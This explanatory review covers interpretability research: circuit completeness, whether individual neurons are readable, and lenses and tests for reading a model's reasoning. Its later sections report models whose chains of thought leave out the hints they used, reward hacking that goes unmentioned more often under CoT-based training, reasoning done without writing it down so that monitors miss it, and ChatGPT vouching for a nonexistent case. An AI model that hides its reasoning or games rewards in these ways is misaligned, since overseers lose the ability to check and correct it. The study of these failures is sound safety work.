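Researchers have no agreed test of whether a circuit contains everything that matters. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a smaller version without the backup heads came even closer, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean the circuit is complete.

They proposed a stricter test. If a circuit $C$ is complete, removing any set of parts $K$ from it should have the same effect as removing them from the whole model $M$. The quantity

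$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

should then be small for every $K$, where $F$ is the average logit difference. With 26 heads there are 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Randomly chosen sets gave small values, but a search for the worst cases found values of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The GPT-2 circuit, one of the most detailed on record, therefore failed the hardest version of its own authors' test.

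Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score falls when more of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from error terms or pruned nodes, so a score of 0.70 can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 87%. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams, because these deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

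### Which of these problems AI agents ease

Automation helps most by reducing the hours people spend on the analysis. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort a graph's features into groups based on their descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. The method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

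When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can also examine many prompts. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a second language model narrowed them down to ten for people to review. Two were interesting, a low yield from 1,000 snippets, but nobody would have read all those graphs by hand. In one, the small model Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about a highway with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model's continuation was about the Flathead River.

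*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process, from the graph to the written labels, and repeated the state-capitals study on Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model used the labels to predict how each group of neurons would affect the output. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real effects when it used automatic labels and 0.65 when it used human ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic labels, because the program generated several labels for each group and kept the one that scored best on this measure.

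Agents help much less with backup heads, rival circuits and the lack of a completeness test. They can run more interventions than a person could, but they need to know which results would refute an explanation, and they are weakest at this. Khan and colleagues gave agents 84 small artificial circuits whose workings were known. The best agents classified 79% of the components correctly and described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Their first hypotheses were usually reasonable, and most failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run or never settled the question.

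An agent's explanation of a circuit in a real model is harder to check because nobody knows the right answer for certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with those in published studies of six tasks, including the GPT-2 name task. The agent did fairly well, but the language model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies. The published explanations also weren't always right. One study described a head as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of varied text the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

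## Were individual neurons readable all along?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake. He had helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects. His essay and related studies make it likely that a short description fits many neurons in recent language models, at least when they are strongly active. They don't show that anyone understands the models, and several of the most quoted figures come from a single model or an easy test.

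### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The standard example of an unreadable neuron comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues used for feature visualisation. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and others, also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons from which later layers could recover it.

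Neurons in language models looked no more readable. In 2023 OpenAI published a project, started by Cammarata, that described neurons automatically. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then had to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Bricken and colleagues later used the same method on SAE items. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

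A neuron may score low because it has no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could describe in 2023, and the share that can be described may be much higher. But a person also did badly with the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, where the median score was 0 out of 14.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons began to look more useful in November 2025, when the research organisation Transluce released a study of circuits built from them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored a candidate circuit $C$ by

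$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons fixed in this way. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, which fixes only the neurons in the circuit and should bring the score down to 0.

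About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. That is roughly the number of SAE items needed, and using neurons avoids the SAE's reconstruction error.

Two changes explain why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. Other researchers had measured the output of the MLP layer, where each number is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' activations before the layer adds them up, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which holds the non-linear parts of the network (such as the attention weights) constant at their values for the current prompt. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is then

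$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference between its activations on the original sentence and on one with the subject's number changed. RelP needs one backward pass through the network. The integrated gradients in this comparison needed ten and found less accurate circuits.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study with neurons. They found groups for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital, much like the groups of transcoder features in Claude. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the activation of one particular neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

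The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, not counting 12 that the researchers excluded by hand. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions for their diagram and left out the other 234, which also influenced the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They built ADAG, the automatic labelling system, partly to deal with this.

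### Cammarata's case

Cammarata's essay went much further than the Transluce study. He began with the old evidence from InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, a plain V should activate the neuron, and a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. Testing this matters because almost any two pictures have some shape in common.

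He also withdraws the car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored a car in the dog neurons, some later neuron should respond to that combination, but he writes that none does. He knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, which other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the network size and training data the same. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original network to 99–100% in the retrained one.

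Cammarata trained further versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The two explanations predict different results for small networks. If superposition were the cause, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things in one neuron. He instead found neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

These results cast doubt on superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1, but they are weaker evidence about language models. A network that classifies photographs probably has far fewer concepts to store than one that predicts text on any subject, so it may have enough neurons not to need superposition.

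Where a neuron still responds to several things, Cammarata usually finds what he calls recursive generalisation, in which the neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. In one example, a neuron for the letters "iy" began to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. Someone who examined the neuron only after training could easily think its triggers were unrelated.

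Studying neurons as they develop makes this explanation more than a story invented afterwards. But someone monitoring this neuron still can't tell from its activation whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself". "Clean" can mean that a neuron's mixture of triggers has a sensible history, or that its activation has one meaning. Cammarata argues mainly for the first, but someone using the neuron as an alarm needs the second.

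For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or negative activation, so it can add its direction to the residual stream or subtract it. He calls these two sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

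Cammarata warns against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the strength below which the auditor ignores an activation. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Some texts that activated the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated, but the next word in them was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata had removed the overall figure from a draft, but put it back because early readers felt lost without one.

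A figure like the 90% from Cammarata's audit is also hard to interpret without the result of the same audit on random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most of the lists even for random directions in BERT, though Cammarata's audit may have used stricter standards.

### Describing, simulating and triggering a neuron

On November 10, 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

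To test how many neurons matter at any moment, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This supports the rest of the study because it suggests that researchers can mostly ignore weak activations, which are the hardest to describe.

The test shows that most of the weak activations are dispensable on average, but not that the remaining ones are readable. A behaviour that affects one token in 100,000 could disappear completely without visibly changing the average loss, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers may be about that rare.

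Tigges and colleagues then traced circuits to identify each neuron's functions. For a given activation, they identified the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons that used it, and they grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". A neuron's activations on two seemingly unrelated texts may belong to the same mode if they have the same causes and effects. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

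Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron in ordinary language. They tested the descriptions in three ways, each time giving a description to a language model that had to rely on it.

In the detection test, the model had to predict whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This rules out wrong descriptions but not vague ones, since "American places" would be enough to separate passages about Colorado from nearly all random text. A stricter test would use closely related passages, such as ones about Utah.

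The 95% is also a poor measure of how well a description would work as an alarm. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

**Simulation.** The model had to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Researchers then switched off the real neuron and put the predicted activations in its place. The score is the share of the restorable damage that the predictions repaired,

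$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the neuron switched off, $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the loss with the simulated activations, and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that a replacement could achieve in this test. If switching off a neuron raised the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and a perfect replacement could bring it back to 2.002, the reported score of 73% would mean a loss of about 2.004.

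Replacing a neuron with a simulation is a harder test than detection, because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. OpenAI's 2023 project scored its predictions mainly by how closely they matched the real activations. But the 73% applies only to replacing a single neuron. Replacing thousands at once would combine their errors, and each layer would pass its errors to the next.

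The model had to use the description to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the top examples might not have been enough to achieve this, which suggests that the agents had found what activates the neuron. Because a language model writes the text, the method also avoids the gibberish that gradient-based optimisation tends to produce.

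The weakness is the same as with feature visualisation. An input that activates a neuron extremely strongly may be a poor guide to its ordinary activity. A passage full of references to Colorado would probably activate a Colorado neuron more than any real article does, but it wouldn't reveal that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells interpretability technology, which is worth more if neurons are easy to read. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, a November 2026 article in The Information, reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The same outlet's newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks.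 All of this is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the results, though it isn't evidence against them.

### Larger models need more neurons

The most detailed outside check so far concerns the 92.2% figure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by an account called inneratom-ai (2026), reports tests of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, whereas Tigges and colleagues had fixed the number of neurons to keep and measured the rise in loss.

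In all four families of dense models (models without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs many more of them.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
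| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share means that larger models are sparser, as Goodfire's account would predict, but the rising number means that a person who wants to follow everything a model does on one token has more to read. Neither trend shows whether the neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a later study of the 90% claim.

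The study also makes the result for Goodfire's own model look less sparse. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched an additional shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share kept was about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%, which is still sparse but about one and a half times the original 7.8%.

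The descriptions may also be less reliable for the dense models. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its values, and that descriptions are most accurate for strong activations. About 6% of neurons are therefore in those ranges on an average token, but Gemma 3 27B needed 21.5%. If its neurons resemble those in Goodfire's model, most of the neurons it relies on at a given moment have activations for which the descriptions are less reliable. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

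Neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai also found that this was largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and they note that its router depends much less on which token it receives, so the same explanation may not apply.

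### Which texts, and which end of the neuron?

Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in each source of text, and any description of a neuron could likewise hold only for the text it was based on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) made this point about Goodfire's work four days after the technical paper came out, and asked which prompts and documents the work was based on.

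The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks. These are good choices because people want interpretability most when a model does something unexpected, and that often starts with unusual text. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. Many descriptions of neurons might fail this standard. For example, someone who has read a passage about Denver doesn't need a Colorado neuron to know its topic.

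Another response is to look at what a neuron writes instead of what activates it. Because each neuron writes along one fixed direction, its effect may be simpler than its list of triggers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which is also an investor in Goodfire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its triggers, but in both cases it adds the token "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

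Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Their results are partly independent support for Cammarata, since they used a different model and method.

The John neuron also shows that one readable neuron may explain little. "Adds John" describes it accurately but leaves out how the model identified the question as being about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is readable in a sense, but only to someone who has found all of them and worked out how they combine.

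### Superposition in the stream

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) thinks that a typical well-trained model compresses concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons, and gives four reasons in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*.

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
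- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors that superposition causes in neurons would probably cost more than it gains.
- VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Gemma 3 27B illustrates the second reason. It has 248 neurons for every number in its residual stream, and all of these neurons have to communicate through that stream. The fourth reason is weaker evidence, because a count of components depends on the method used to find them. Linsefors presents all this as her current belief rather than as a result.

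If she is right, the difficulty lies in the connections between neurons rather than in the neurons themselves. Two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional stream typically overlap by a little over 1%, so each neuron's output slightly affects nearly every later neuron, including those with unrelated functions. A researcher who multiplies the weights together to see which neurons influence one another will therefore find a great many connections, most of which may serve no purpose.

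Three Anthropic researchers had described this problem two months before Cammarata's essay, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). They use the term "interference weights" for connections that join two readable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Circuit tracing had already revealed many likely examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active together. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study the problem because nobody had yet been able to identify specific interference weights in a trained transformer.

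They still describe neurons as polysemantic, so they don't share Cammarata's starting point. But their argument applies even if he is right, because it assumes that the components are readable and concerns the weights between them.

### Ninety per cent of the neurons, 0.01% of the model

Three researchers criticised the essay soon after it appeared. *MIT Technology Review* reported their objections, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw little reason to change his overall view of interpretability.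 According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Potts made his criticism before the technical paper came out. The paper answers part of it by reporting experiments that could have failed. The other part still stands, because a list of accurate descriptions doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He has also said that some people took his claims too far and that he isn't offering a full solution.

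Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles with one main job, while Hilton's is about how much of a model's workings anybody understands. A person could similarly know every word in a contract without understanding what it commits them to. Neither number is precise, because the 90% depends on thresholds and there is no agreed way to calculate what fraction of a model people understand.

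Even if every neuron in Gemma 3 27B had a perfect one-line description, a reader would need about 286,000 of them to account for a single token, by inneratom-ai's count. Reading them at one per second would take 79 hours, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take nine years. That is less than the 42 years needed to read every activation, but still impractical. The descriptions would also leave out the attention heads, which determine what information reaches each neuron.

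Answering a narrower question takes far fewer neurons, as the 257 in the Dallas circuit show. For many practical purposes, it is therefore more useful to compare neurons with other tools for the same job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their triggers and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE items had done worse than linear probes. For steering a model, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

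Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of a finetuned model with those of the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in the finetuned model. Using the same approach, they found evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, only hide it.

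## Can a model's reasoning be read in words instead of pictures?

A model's reasoning can partly be read in words. A short account in plain language would be far more convenient than hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions. Researchers have tried to get one by asking the model to explain its reasoning, converting its activations directly into words, and training a second model to answer questions about the activations.

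The model's own account is the easiest to read, but it can leave out what decided the answer, and the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The other two methods can reveal some of this unwritten reasoning, but converting activations gives little more than lists of single words, and the second model's output is sometimes made up.

### Asking the model

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the two parallel paths that their circuit tracing had found.

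*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) gives a general reason to expect such mismatches. A model writes an explanation of an earlier answer as it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the activations that led to the answer. In Sarkar's example, New York lawyers who had used ChatGPT for a legal brief asked it whether one of the cases it cited was real. The case didn't exist, but ChatGPT said it was real and named databases where they could find it.

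Sarkar also argues that a model's explanation can't reflect its computation if the model has no access to information about its own processing. Transformers may have such access. While a model writes an explanation, its attention heads can use information that earlier layers stored at every previous position, including the positions where it computed the answer. In principle, then, a model could explain itself accurately, but a fluent explanation isn't evidence that it has done so.

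A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for an explanation. Each token in it becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the written steps can be part of the computation, though not necessarily all of it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test this by adding an influence that they know about and checking whether the model mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
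2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought says that the model used the hint.

Some answers change by chance, so a careful test also measures how often the answer changes without a hint.

For the newest models, the evidence comes from broader tests. Some tests in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* make a controlled change to the input and check whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can detect the effect of that change. Other tests check whether the monitor can tell that the model cheated. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour on the company's standard set of tests than those of earlier models.

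The best-known result from the hint test is older and comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

The same model did much better on a test without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and separately "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. A chain of thought can therefore be almost free of contradictions and still omit the reason for an answer. The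 hint test is also limited, because it detects only the influences that researchers have planted.

Training can make these omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run whose training signal depended partly on the chain of thought. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, and hacking itself became somewhat more common. In a comparable run that hid the chain of thought from the training process, the share of unmentioned hacks stayed about the same.

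### Reasoning that nobody writes down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before it has to produce a token. A model that needs more steps can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. If a problem requires the model to do this, the text is likely to contain the important steps. This is less likely for models that can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

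OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Further training can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

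draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. The post also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. That would let it carry out more steps before each token.

Outside tests suggest that the change is large. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student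 about six minutes.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) examines the reasoning that Astra writes down. Companies often hide a model's raw chain of thought, so the researchers gave Astra a tool that induced it to record its intermediate reasoning. They found that Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. The recorded reasoning may differ from the hidden chain of thought, but when the researchers compared the two on open models, they performed equally well.

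A chain of thought that skips routine steps may be enough for checking a proof, but it is less useful for finding out what else influenced the answer. That requires looking at the activations.

### From activations to words

The logit lens applies $W_U$, the matrix that turns a transformer's final residual stream into token scores, to the stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often works in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model may store the same concept along a different direction.

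Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it with the formula

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{i \le j}\;\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $i$, and $h_j^{L}$ is the stream after the last layer, $L$, at the same or a later position $j$. The derivative measures how much a small change in one number early on alters each number at the end. The researchers averaged these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, they computed

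$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\bigr)$$

and listed the tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

Suppose a model's stream has only two numbers. A middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), but $W_U$ computes the score for "spider" from the second number, so the logit lens gives it a score of 0. If raising the first number by 1 in the middle layer raises the second by an average of 0.8 in the final layer, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 0.8.

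The average matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. The spider direction makes "8" more likely in a question about legs, and it might make "scream" more likely in a horror story. Over 1,000 prompts, these effects should mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to make the model say "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits one linear map to each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the final answer early, which makes it less useful for finding the intermediate steps.

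### Turning a spider into an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the J-lens readings from the middle layers.

That alone doesn't show that Claude uses the concept. For a causal test, the researchers took the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", measured how much of each the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

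$$h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c)-c\bigr), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ holds the two amounts, $V^{\dagger}$ measures those amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest stays the same. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6".

Swaps of this kind produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs, and that the swaps don't work merely because the spider direction also encodes the answer "8".

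A stricter test gave much better evidence than a readable list of words. The researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, then split each representation into a part made of up to 25 J-lens directions, which usually explained only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading to the J-lens directions in later layers.

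Other results show unwritten reasoning more directly. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

Writing and internal reasoning can partly replace each other. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at solving school maths problems directly, but its performance fell less when it could write out the steps. These findings show that models can reason without writing the reasoning down. They are weaker evidence about whether models are doing this more, although larger models were generally better at keeping a requested thought active while copying text.

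Another experiment also bears on Sarkar's argument. The researchers told Claude that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations, then injected the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the user's message. Claude correctly reported the word in most trials, so a model can evidently report some of its internal state. This doesn't make its ordinary explanations reliable, because a model can describe the arithmetic method taught in school whether or not it used that method.

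### Clearer readings from early layers

In about the first third of Claude's layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation, because the derivatives the lens uses have to pass backwards through every later layer, and errors build up on the way.

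The R-lens calculates them differently, using three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is an older XAI method that starts from a model's output and passes credit for it back through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. The R-lens adopted LRP by way of *RelP*, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons.

- **Rescaling.** The model rescales the stream before each layer. The rule treats the scaling factor as a constant.
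- **Curves.** Neurons in many models use the curve $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. At $z = -1.28$ the output is −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so the ordinary derivative is zero and the neuron seems irrelevant. The rule holds the sigmoid at its current value of 0.22. Multiplying that by −1.28 gives the correct output.
- **Products.** If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, ordinary gradients credit each factor with the entire 12, for a total of 24. This is the same double counting that gave "not" and "bad" more than the whole score in leave-one-out. The rule gives each factor 6.

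On open models, words often appeared much earlier with these rules.

| Text | Token examined | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" | "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | "Jordan" | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| A sentence with a typing error | "aganst" | "against" | Layer 4 | Never |

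The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction, which suggests that the R-lens directions are closer to the ones the models use. But this test changed only the second-to-last token of each prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model uses the "Japan" that appears at "sushi" in layer 2. That "Japan" could just be an association with the word.

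The J++ lens deals with another source of noise. Some positions in a text produce very erratic derivatives, but the J-lens weights all positions equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a matrix for each cluster, and combine the matrices with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. They also adopt the R-lens rules and filter out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The filtering needs care because it makes a reading look cleaner without making the matrix more accurate.

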